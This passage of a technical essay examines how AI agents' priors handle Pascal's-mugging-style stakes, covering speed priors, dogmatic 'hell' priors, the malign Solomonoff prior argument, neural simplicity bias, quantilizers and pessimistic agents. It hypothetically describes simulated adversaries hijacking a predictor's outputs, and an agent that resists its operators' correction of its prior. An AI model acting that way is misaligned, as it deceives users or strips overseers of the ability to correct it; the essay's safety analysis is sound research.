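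Russell shows that separability proves too much. He lets W be the St Petersburg gamble with happy lives as prizes, and defines two other lotteries, X and Y, which also depend on a bonus coin. X and Y each give a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, always one life fewer than W at the same probability. The table gives the number of lives in each case.

| Lottery | Bonus heads, first heads on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Bonus tails, first heads on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 |
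| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

W is better than X and better than Y by stochastic dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Separability then implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. But the last row is twice the first, so the two combinations produce the same number of lives in every case.

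Hayden Wilkinson's Indology argument for fanaticism replaces the distant galaxy with ancient India. Suppose an agent refuses long shots and is very unsure how much good ancient India contained. If its uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding that unknown value to both options can make the long shot better by stochastic dominance. Yet the agent would refuse the long shot if it learned the true value, whatever it was. This violates a reflection principle: if someone knows she would prefer an option after learning the facts, whatever they are, she should prefer it already. Russell replies that reflection, like separability, is inconsistent with fanaticism when it is fully general. The two St Petersburg tickets illustrate the conflict. A fanatic knows that once she learns what the first pays, she will want to exchange it for the second, whatever the amount. So by reflection, she should prefer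 the second from the start.

Russell finds neither argument persuasive as it stands, but he shows that restricted versions of both principles still lead to fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every consistent view very strange. A natural restriction is to apply separability only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This rules out the contradiction with W, X and Y, which needs infinitely many outcomes, but not the argument from the distant galaxy, which needs only three. But an agent with a universal prior sees infinitely many possible outcomes for every action, so the restricted principle would never apply to its choices.

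## Other priors, and hypotheses shaped by hostile agents

A designer who wants to keep linear utility, and doesn't want the agent to ignore small probabilities, has to change the prior. Besides penalising influence over others, a prior can penalise hypotheses that take a long time to compute, or promises simply for being large.

### Charging for computing time

The universal prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thought this unrealistic. If a machine is computing our world, it presumably has limited resources, so a world that takes longer to compute should be less probable. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) postulates that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. Schmidhuber calls the resulting prior the speed prior.

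Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant with a simpler formula. The prior probability of a string of observations x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one more bit of code. A 30-bit program that needs 2²⁰ steps gets a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. Schmidhuber's original prior turns out to be the same, up to a constant factor, except that it charges twice for length, so this program would get 2⁻⁸⁰.

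Both priors still predict well. If the data come from a program that uses no randomness and whose running time is polynomial in the length of its output, the number of wrong predictions grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Filan and colleagues also proved a bound for random sources under the variant, but whether one holds for Schmidhuber's prior is an open question.

Unlike the universal prior, the speed priors are computable, though hardly practical. The algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the data, and the algorithm for the variant takes doubly exponential time. No polynomial-time program can compute either prior. If one could, Putnam's 1963 argument could be used to construct a quickly computable sequence that the prior always predicted wrongly.

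### When a time penalty makes the sums converge

Suppose each hypothesis is a program that eventually stops, and that computing one life takes at least s steps. A program that runs for t steps then contains at most t/s lives. With a prior of 2⁻ᴷ/t, it contributes at most

2⁻ᴷ/t × t/s = 2⁻ᴷ/s

to the expected number of lives. The total is at most 1/s, because the weights 2⁻ᴷ add up to at most one. In Hänni's family of programs, simulating m↑↑↑m lives takes at least m↑↑↑m steps, so the penalty cancels the payoff.

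As a computation gets longer, the penalty has to grow at least as fast as the utility the computation can contain. If a computation of t steps could contain t² utility, a penalty of 1/t would not be enough.

For programs that never stop, it has to grow slightly faster. Consider a K-bit program that prints 1s for ever, and an agent that values every 1 equally. The probability of seeing at least n of them is about 2⁻ᴷ/n, so the expected number is about

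2⁻ᴷ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which is infinite. The divergence is very slow, since the sum in brackets has only reached about 185 after 10⁸⁰ terms, and a penalty of 1/t² would remove it. But the speed prior itself sits just on the wrong side of the line. Schmidhuber derives from it that our universe will last 2ⁿ times longer than it has lasted so far with a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. If the probability is close to that limit, the future is a St Petersburg gamble, in which every doubling adds the same amount to the expected lifetime.

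The formula also penalizes only the time a program takes to print the observations. Hänni's programs print the agent's stored past first and then simulate the happy lives in a workspace the agent never sees, so the formula would not penalize those simulations. A designer would have to penalize every step that utility depends on.

The time penalty also doesn't help if value can be written down without being computed. Suppose the agent's utility is the number shown on a screen. Printing a 1,000-digit number takes about 1,000 steps, which adds a penalty of only ten bits, while the utility is around 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A paperclip maximiser has a similar problem if a program can specify "this paperclip, 3↑↑↑3 times" without modelling each copy separately. The penalty relies on valuable things taking computation to produce, which is plausible for conscious lives but less so for anything else.

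A participant in a forum discussion of Pascal's mugging suggested a steeper penalty. Every computation has a fixed chance of 1/R of failing at each step, so a program that needs t steps gets a weight of

2⁻ᴷ × (1 − 1/R)^t

This falls exponentially once t is well above R. At t = R the factor is about 0.37, and at t = 100R it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The sums converge for any utility that grows as a fixed power of t. The agent would estimate R from its surroundings and raise the estimate the longer things kept running.

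Letting the agent learn R, however, undoes much of the benefit. If the agent treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable, the average chance of surviving t steps is 1/(t + 1), which is Schmidhuber's penalty again. The result is worse if the agent instead gives simple values of R a high prior. Because 3↑↑↑3 is simple, the agent gives R = 3↑↑↑3 a fairly high probability, and programs that run for up to that many steps receive almost no penalty.

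### What a time penalty buys and what it costs

The leverage penalty lowers the probability that the agent controls 3↑↑↑3 people, but not the probability that so many people exist. A time penalty lowers both, which answers two objections that the combined prior could not. Christiano pointed out that a universe of 3↑↑↑3 ordinary people raises the stakes of choosing a sandwich, even if nobody is in a special position. A steep enough time penalty makes the expected population finite, so such universes no longer dominate. Mennen described an endless list of worlds, each with N times as many copies of the agent as the last. Each world also takes about N times as long to compute as the last, so the time penalty offsets the extra copies and the total weight of the list converges. Each world then counts roughly in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ, and the agent can compare benefactors with impostors by the length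 of their descriptions.

Anyone who adopts this prior must be nearly certain that the universe is not enormous, and Christiano said he had never heard a serious argument for that. The physicist with the short equations for dark energy would again have a problem. She could accept the equations as a description of what her telescopes have seen so far, but she would have to expect the world to stop before anyone could use them to run a googolplex of lives.

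Schmidhuber accepts such consequences and presents them as predictions. Apparent randomness in physics, such as the timing of radioactive decay, should come from a fast algorithm that nobody has found yet. Large quantum computers should not work well, because an ordinary computer would need exponentially many steps to simulate them.

Evidence can overcome the penalty for numbers of this size. If simulating n quantum bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, the penalty is about n bits. An agent could then collect that much evidence by watching a machine with 1,000 quantum bits solve suitable problems.

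A more worrying case can't be settled by evidence. Suppose that computing the whole observable universe takes 10¹²⁰ steps, while computing only what reaches the agent's senses takes 10⁴⁰. The second program saves a factor of 10⁸⁰, or 266 bits. If the instructions for leaving out the rest take fewer bits than that, the agent will conclude that distant galaxies are only appearances. It may conclude the same about people it has never met. Both programs predict exactly the same observations, so nothing the agent sees will change its mind. An altruistic agent that reached this conclusion would no longer believe that most of the people it was built to help exist.

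### Scaling the prior to the promise

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, proposes making the prior fall in proportion to the reward offered, whatever the reward is. It considers three ways the probability of a promise could shrink as the promise grows.

If the probability shrinks more slowly than the reward grows, the stranger keeps raising his offer until the agent accepts. If it shrinks faster, the agent refuses large offers, but the stranger can split one into many small ones, for example by asking for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once. According to the essay, only strict proportion avoids both tricks, because the total is then the same however he divides it.

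That isn't quite right. Suppose the stranger either promises $20,000 for $20 or makes 2,000 separate offers of $10 for a penny.

| Probability of a promise of N dollars | Expected return on $20 | Expected return on each penny | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/√N | $141 | $3.16 | Accepts both |
| 1/N² | $0.00005 | $0.10 | Refuses the large offer, accepts the small ones |
| 1/N | $1 | $1 | Refuses the large offer, accepts the small ones |
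| 0.9 × price/N | $18 | $0.009 | Refuses both |

A probability of 1/N fails in the same way as 1/N², by allowing the same haggling as a leverage penalty without a complexity penalty. Only the last rule is consistent. The essay seems to use that rule, since its agent with a constant of 0.9 accepts no muggings and its agent with 1.1 accepts them all. But the rule absurdly makes a stranger twice as believable when he doubles his price for the same promise.

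The essay's other idea is that the agent learns the constant, which drops whenever a stranger fails to deliver. Once it falls below 1, the agent stops paying, so its losses are finite. This works for strangers who promise money by tomorrow, but not for one who says he saved 3↑↑↑3 lives in another universe, because the agent never sees him fail.

Gwern also objects that Hanson's penalty would make humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming one in hundreds of billions or trillions. Gwern's own rule has the same consequence, since stopping global warming is also a large benefit. Evidence can overcome the penalty in both cases, because offsetting odds of one in a trillion takes only about 40 bits, and a climate scientist has far more evidence than that.

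The hardest part is justifying the rule other than by its results, and the essay acknowledges that its justification is informal. It suggests that 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description only because of the mathematical notation we happen to use. In other languages its description would be enormous, and the average length over all languages might be 3↑↑↑↑3 itself. The first problem with this argument is that a language without arrow notation can define it in a fixed number of bits, so a number that is simple in one language is still fairly simple in most others. The second is that a description of N bits would give a prior of 2^(−N), which falls much faster than 1/N and so is the kind of prior the essay rejects.

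### The choice of reference machine

The essay is right that description length depends on a choice of language. In the theory, this means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice matters little for prediction, because a different machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

Agents have no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct universal priors that make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly. Their proofs use rewards between 0 and 1, so the result does not depend on unbounded utility.

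Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy, such as "do nothing". Now imagine a world that behaves exactly like the agent's ordinary expectations for as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives it zero reward for ever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this hell. The dogmatic prior gives the hell world a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary universal prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε), for some small number ε. A departure from the policy can only pay off if the hell world isn't real, so it is worth at most

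ε/(1 + ε) < ε

As long as the agent expects more than ε from doing nothing, it does nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until it disobeys.

The same construction can keep an agent following a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. The agent would then do worse than one that guesses at random.

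A dogmatic machine needs little distortion of the prior. With ε at one in a thousand, it can imitate the ordinary machine using programs about ten bits longer. No hypothesis therefore loses more than a factor of about a thousand in weight, and a predictor that used the dogmatic machine would have a total log loss at most about ten bits higher, however long it ran.

Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A designer could require that the machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs, but would then have to justify the choice of standard machine. This requirement may also fail to exclude the dogmatic prior, since a policy like "do nothing" is very short. Markus Müller tried to average over all machines, weighting each by how easily the others can imitate it, and proved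 that no stable set of weights exists.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Such an agent eventually learns to do well on average in every computable world, in a weak technical sense. But it has to keep trying actions that it believes to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the formal standard by entering an inescapable trap, because no action available there would do better.

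A complexity penalty is therefore not a neutral starting point for an agent. Any ordinary programming language is probably far from dogmatic, but that is the designer's judgement, not a mathematical result. The leverage penalty doesn't correct a bad choice of language, because only the agent's own fate is at stake in the hell world.

### Programs with agents inside

Leike and Hutter's bad priors arise only when the machine is badly chosen. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might mislead its users even on a reasonable machine, because some of its shortest programs contain intelligent beings who want to mislead those users.

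Suppose an AI uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and people base important decisions on the predictions. The intended program simulates our universe from its laws of physics. It must also specify where the camera is and how to convert its readings into bits. Nothing in the laws of physics distinguishes the camera from other objects, so specifying its location takes many bits.

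A rival program simulates another, very simple universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The program must also specify an output channel, such as one cell read at regular intervals. If the rules allow life to evolve, the universe's inhabitants may gradually gain control of more of it. Some of them may work out that their universe has a short description, and that anyone who uses the universal prior will treat whatever appears in a conspicuous place there as a prediction. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to take over the channel.

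They would then simulate universes like ours and look for someone relying on the prior. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how they might choose whom to target. With enough computing power, they could sample civilisations, find the data to which each applies the prior, and favour the cases where a false prediction would best serve their goals. They would copy the camera's past record accurately and change only the prediction that matters.

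The simulators gain an advantage by choosing their targets. Suppose the honest program needs 200 bits to point to the camera, and only one data stream in a quadrillion feeds an important decision. The simulators consider only the important streams, so their program needs about 50 fewer bits to point to the camera. If their universe and its output channel take fewer than 50 bits more to describe than our physics does, their program has more weight than the honest one.

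An honest program could also specify "a data stream on which somebody bases important predictions". But it has to define this in very few bits, while the simulators can think as much as they like without making their program longer.

The proven limit on the universal prior's losses only partly protects against the simulators. They lose most of their weight with each false prediction, so they can't mislead anyone for long. That is good enough for weather forecasts, but a single well-timed error could be disastrous in a decision about whether to switch on a dangerous machine.

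### How strong is the argument?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that the scenario makes sense. The simulators live inside a computable program, and the universal prior isn't computable, so they can't simulate a person who really uses it. They can only simulate someone who uses an approximation. That approximation would contain simulators who use a cruder one, and so on, and it isn't clear that their conclusions would carry over to someone who uses the universal prior itself.

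An ideal user is too hard for the simulators to imitate, but Christiano's defenders can answer that real users will also have only approximations. Those approximations, however, must run on real machines, which don't have enough computing power for a program that simulates a universe until it produces a civilisation. The danger would therefore have to come from an AI that reasons about the simulators in the abstract, as people do when they discuss the argument.

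David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument for the prior being malign depends little on Solomonoff's method and that a more general one can replace it. If he is right, a different prior won't necessarily remove the problem, because any agent that takes seriously the possibility of living in a simulation has to ask who might be running it and what they want.

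In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. He became somewhat less sceptical of the argument because the universal prior treats its user as standing outside the world it predicts, although a real predictor is part of that world. He thinks this mistake may give Adversaria an opportunity to attack, but he still has many reservations about whether the attack would succeed.

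A commenter under Wyeth's post suspected that the problem is more one of decision theory than of belief, since an agent could refuse to do what the simulators want. This resembles Mowshowitz's policy towards the stranger in the alley. If the agent never gives in, nobody gains by simulating it. The reply is promising for an agent that chooses policies, but a pure predictor only reports the probabilities that its prior and data imply, and somebody else acts on them.

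A time penalty should weaken the attack, but it is hard to say by how much. The hostile program has to run a whole civilisation and its simulations of us before each output. If this takes 10³⁰ times as many steps as the honest program, the penalty is 100 bits, twice what the simulators saved by choosing their target. But our own physics may also take many steps to compute, and the simulators may have found shortcuts, which the honest program lacks, for predicting a camera. In that case the penalty could even favour them.

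A strict limit on running time is more reliable, because it removes every program that runs long enough for life to evolve inside it. Another commenter under Wyeth's post prefers this form of induction for thinking about advanced AI. It keeps a version of the usual guarantee, that it does only a limited number of bits worse than any efficient predictor. The limit also removes the program that correctly simulates our universe from the beginning, so the agent has to use rougher models, as scientists do.

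The leverage penalty may make false predictions more likely. Suppose the true hypothesis implies that 10⁸⁰ future lives depend on the AI's prediction. By Yudkowsky's estimate, the penalty for that much influence is about 226 bits. In the simulators' hypothesis, the AI is simulated and has little influence over anybody, so the penalty is almost zero. The AI can't tell the two hypotheses apart by observing its surroundings, because the simulated surroundings look the same. If the prior instead divides each universe's weight among all its nodes, a simulated AI is also in a rare position, but the simulators can make that position less rare by running more copies.

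Maximising expected utility partly offsets this loss when the agent acts. The honest hypothesis loses 226 bits of probability, but its stakes are larger by about the same factor, so it still affects the agent's decisions. The penalty also stops the simulators from bribing the agent with a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives. It doesn't protect people who ask the AI only for its probabilities, because they would receive the 226-bit distortion without the stakes that offset it.

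## Building a prior into a system that changes itself

If an agent calculates with an explicit prior, a designer can install the combined prior or a speed prior by editing the formula. AIXI, for example, weights every hypothesis by 2⁻ᴷ, so a designer could add a leverage penalty by changing that weight to 2⁻ᴷ/N. But no machine can run AIXI, and the AI systems people use today have no such formula to edit.

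Those systems are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The network has an implicit prior, because many functions fit the same examples and training arrives at some of them far more often than others. The network's architecture, initial weights, training method and data all affect which functions training favours. A designer can change all of these, but none of them is a setting for how strongly the network discounts hypotheses in which it has great influence.

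### How strongly networks favour simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured an implicit prior of this kind. Their networks take seven bits as input and return one bit. A function is therefore a list of 128 answers, one for each possible input, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The team gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Because nobody can compute K itself, they estimated each function's complexity from how far its list of answers could be compressed.

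The probability of a function of complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, the complexity penalty of the universal prior. The number of such functions grows as 2ᴷ, which this penalty cancels, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. When Mingard and colleagues drew the initial weights from a wider range, the penalty became weaker. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always computed one of them.

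The team then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing. When the target function was simple, the networks with the stronger penalty made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one. Both did badly on very complex targets. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

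With a hundred million draws, the experiment can directly measure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁸, or 27 bits. It therefore shows a complexity penalty in the range that matters for ordinary learning, but not how a network treats a 200-bit story about a visitor from outside the simulation.

A theoretical result covers much longer programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision. Many training methods include weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Musat proves that the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute a function f grows in proportion to

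K(f) / log₂ K(f)

A weight of limited precision holds only a few bits, but its position among the other weights holds about log₂ K(f) more. A function with a million-bit description therefore needs roughly 50,000 non-zero weights. Training that found the best trade-off between fitting the data and keeping weights small would produce an explanation about as simple as the most probable one under the universal prior.

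Real training may not find that optimum. Even if it did, it would produce only one explanation, and an expected-utility calculation also needs the probabilities of all the others. Musat's preliminary work suggests that the usual random distributions of weights don't reproduce the universal prior over functions.

The strength of the penalty also varies between designs. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites findings that the strength depends on the activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a stronger bias towards simple functions than an older design called the LSTM. According to work described in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), this bias is so strong that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which transformers fail to learn.

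More data can overcome the preference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the explanation with the lowest total cost in bits,

L + n × D

where L is the length of the explanation, n the number of training examples, and D the average number of bits the explanation wastes on each example. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes a tenth of a bit per example, while the correct rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes nothing. The shortcut is cheaper up to 10,000 examples, and the correct rule is cheaper after that. Marty and colleagues tested the model on images of digits that also carried misleading colours and watermarks. As the training set grew, the networks switched between these features in the order the model predicted.

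### Training a network on random programs

A designer can also try to teach a network a chosen prior through its training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this for Solomonoff's prior. They generated random programs, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Short programs appear more often than long ones, so a network that predicted these sequences perfectly would use a version of the universal prior with limits on program length and running time.

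Larger networks predicted better. All of them beat a rough benchmark calculated from the programs that generated the sequences, though the networks never saw those programs. The largest transformers matched the best possible predictor on a simpler family of sequences, for which that predictor is known. Transformers trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they failed on sequences four times longer than those in training, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that any of their networks predicts universally.

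The same method might teach a network a leverage penalty. The designer would generate worlds with many inhabitants, pick one inhabitant of each at random, and train the network on what that inhabitant observes. By Hanson's argument, at most c/N of the examples would come from an inhabitant who controls N others. But Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on about 64 million sequences. A data set of that size would probably include no one who controls more than a few billion others, so the network's treatment of larger stakes would depend on how it extrapolated.

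None of these studies tests for a leverage penalty, and nobody seems to have found one in a trained network or trained a network to have one. The functions in Mingard's experiment don't describe agents who affect anybody. A language model may learn from human writing that strangers who promise fortunes for five dollars are usually lying, and so refuse them. But that belief is about strangers, and it won't necessarily grow stronger in proportion to the number promised.

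### Why training leaves tiny probabilities unsettled

Training corrects a network's probabilities only when mistakes in them noticeably raise its loss. Suppose an ideal predictor would give the stranger's story a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, but a trained network gives it 2⁻³⁰. The mistake raises the network's average loss on that prediction by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ bits, too little to detect in any training run. But it multiplies the expected value of the stranger's offer by 2¹⁷⁰ for an agent that uses the network's probabilities and has linear utility. If the network gives the story 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ instead, the extra loss is only about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁸ bits, but the agent needs 800 more bits of evidence to believe the story than the ideal predictor would.

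Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a predictor whose total expected loss is at most η bits above that of the ideal mixture. Averaged over all worlds in proportion to their prior probability, its additional squared error is at most about 0.69 × η. In a single world with a K-bit description, however, the additional error can be on the order of

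η × 2ᴷ

The proof takes a beginning of a sequence that has probability q under the ideal mixture and replaces the next n predictions after it with coin tosses. This adds at most q × n bits of expected loss, so if η extra bits are allowed, about η/q predictions can be replaced. If the allowance is a thousandth of a bit, that is about a million predictions after a beginning with probability 2⁻³⁰. After one with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, it is about 10⁵⁷, so we can't infer from good average performance what the network does after such an improbable beginning. Li and Teng also point out that a predictor trained on finite data may give zero probability to something it has never seen.

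One remedy is to include more of the rare cases in training. If they make up a fraction λ of the examples, the part of the error bound that depends on η falls to about η/λ. If one example in a hundred were a stranger's offer, the factor of 2²⁰⁰ would fall to 100. But the designer has to anticipate these cases, and an agent with linear utility can be misled by any improbable hypothesis with a large enough payoff.

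### When an agent keeps its prior

Suppose an agent with prior P can rewrite itself to use another prior, P′. It has to judge the change before making it, so it uses P. It expects a successor with P to choose the acts that are best according to P, and a successor with P′ to choose differently in some situations. By its present standards, the second successor can therefore never do better:

EU(keep P) ≥ EU(switch to P′)

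where P supplies the probabilities on both sides. The same reasoning applies to a change of utility function.

This argument applies to a bad prior as well as a good one. An agent that assigns a probability of one in a googolplex to having a googolplex of descendants will reject a less sceptical prior, because it expects a successor with that prior to waste resources on people who will almost certainly never exist. An agent with only a complexity penalty and a limit on program length will reject a leverage penalty, because it expects a successor with the penalty to refuse strangers who might save 3↑↑↑3 lives. Without such a limit, its expected utilities are undefined and it has no reason to keep or replace its prior.

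The standard formal treatment is *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). In their model, each action includes a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use next. The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates that choice:

- If it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, it adopts one that gives every outcome the highest score.
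- If it ignores the effects of changing itself, it may make a harmful change because it sees no difference between the options.
- If it predicts how its changed self will act and judges the results by its current utility function, its later selves continue to act optimally by its current standards.

The last result assumes an agent that can calculate the best action, has utilities between 0 and 1, and gives less weight to later rewards. It also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its code. Everitt and colleagues focus on changes to the policy and the utility function, but a prior affects the world only through the policy it produces, so the argument extends to priors.

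An agent that doesn't meet these assumptions may have good reasons to change. If strangers seek out agents that are known to pay, the agent gains by becoming one that refuses. If its computing power is limited, it may replace its prior with an approximation that takes less computation. An agent with the combined prior expects to save at most about 10⁻²⁹⁹ lives by paying in response to a 1,000-bit story, so even a tiny reduction in computing time could justify deleting the code that would let it respond to evidence for such stories. Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should revise its prior when it sees something it had thought nearly impossible, but the agent will likewise keep this rule only if it approves of the rule's expected results.

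Preserving the prior would be harder for a trained network, even if it tried to, because it has no formula to copy. A successor with a different architecture or different data could end up with a different implicit prior.

### Too weak or too strong

If an agent is likely to keep its first prior, the designer has to consider whether a leverage penalty that is too weak or one that is too strong would do less damage. The first lets anyone manipulate the agent by claiming that the stakes are huge, while the second makes the agent disregard real large-scale effects, including those of its own actions.

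Suppose the designer intends a penalty of 1/N but gets the exponent wrong by one hundredth. The table shows how this changes the weight that an improbable claim has in the agent's decisions.

| Number of lives at stake | Penalty too weak (1/N^0.99) | Penalty too strong (1/N^1.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁹ | 1.2 times the intended weight | 0.8 times |
| 10⁸⁰ | 6.3 times | 0.16 times |
| A googolplex | 10^(10⁹⁸) times | 10^(−10⁹⁸) times |

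Making the penalty slightly too weak or too strong matters little at stakes of up to 10⁸⁰. Beyond that, if the penalty is too weak, the sums diverge again and the largest numbers determine everything the agent does. A penalty that is too strong makes the sums converge, but the agent then ignores a googolplex of lives even if the evidence for them is good. A designer who can't get the exponent exactly right should therefore prefer a penalty that is slightly too strong.

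A larger mistake in that direction is dangerous at ordinary stakes too. Suppose an AI has 300 bits of evidence that one of its experiments could cause human extinction and prevent 10⁸⁰ future lives. With a penalty of 1/N, it believes the evidence. With a penalty of 1/N², it gives the claim odds of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ and counts the expected loss as about 20 billion lives. It would run the experiment for any benefit larger than that, although the true stakes are about 5 × 10⁶⁹ times higher.

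More evidence won't correct an agent whose penalty is too weak, because the hypotheses that mislead it fit everything it has seen. If the penalty is too strong, enough evidence could in principle correct the agent, but it may never be able to collect that much. In either case, someone else would have to change the prior after deployment.

People would probably notice a weak penalty sooner, since an agent that gives away its money for absurd promises is hard to miss. But they may find it harder to fix. The agent thinks there is a small probability that switching to a better prior would lead to 3↑↑↑3 deaths, so it considers almost any effort to prevent the switch worthwhile. Its operators could promise to save even more lives if it cooperates, but anybody else could then promise more than they did.

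An agent with too strong a penalty sees much less at stake in being corrected, so it has less reason to resist. But it may behave sensibly for years, until it faces a decision with very large consequences. If it gets that decision wrong, there may be no chance to correct it afterwards. A designer can look for this fault by testing the agent on simulated high-stakes decisions, although the agent may give them little weight for the same reason it would give little weight to real ones.

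### Choosing from the better part of what people do

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes one safeguard that limits the damage a wrong prior can do, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution γ over possible acts, such as those of a competent person in the same position. It ranks the acts by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those acts at random, in proportion to γ. At q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

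No act becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under γ. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses act a, and c(a) the harm the act would do, where c is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

If q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the person it is based on. Taylor also proves that no other way of choosing actions has higher expected utility while guaranteeing this limit for every possible cost function.

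The limit holds even if the quantilizer ranks acts using a wrong prior. Suppose one person in a million would pay the stranger in the alley. A quantilizer with q set to one in a hundred pays with probability at most one in 10,000, whatever number he names. Its designer can also avoid infinite sums by letting c be the probability of a disaster, which is never more than one.

In return, the quantilizer gives up rare, brilliant plans. If people would come up with the best plan once in a trillion tries, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in ten billion. The guarantee also depends on γ. If a network learns γ from examples of human behaviour, its probabilities for rare and terrible acts may be badly wrong, as Li and Teng's result shows for other rare events. The quantilizer can then multiply those probabilities by 1/q.

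Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If a disaster requires ten particular acts in a row, each can become 100 times as probable, so the whole sequence can become 10²⁰ times as probable. The quantilizer might also be able to build an unrestricted maximiser. If people would do this once in a million tries, the quantilizer might do it once in 10,000.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

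Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

Suppose it has three models.

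| Model | Posterior probability | Reward for act A | Reward for act B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An expected-reward maximiser chooses A, which is worth 0.81 on average compared with 0.57 for B. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers all three models. A could then earn nothing, while B earns at least 0.5, so the agent chooses B. With β at 0.85, it leaves out the third model and chooses A.

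The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human. Cohen and Hutter prove that making the agent pessimistic enough can bring the chance that it ever causes a given kind of event that has not happened before as close to zero as the designer likes. The designer doesn't have to list the events to avoid. The agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

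The first guarantee relies on models like Leike and Hutter's hell. For any new kind of event, the agent considers a world that has behaved normally until now but gives no reward after that event. Nothing the agent has observed counts against this world, so it avoids the event unless the mentor causes it first. Unlike an agent with a dogmatic prior, this agent can learn from its mentor that a new act is safe.

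This agent doesn't need a leverage penalty, because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and it ignores the least probable models. It still depends on its prior to some extent, because its list of models must include the true one and β must be high enough to keep both that model and the relevant hell in consideration. Cohen and Hutter's agent is also an ideal that no computer could run in full. It won't do anything new on its own initiative, even when that would be beneficial, so if something unprecedented happened, it would have to wait for its mentor to respond.

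### Must a strong AI maximise utility over the whole world?

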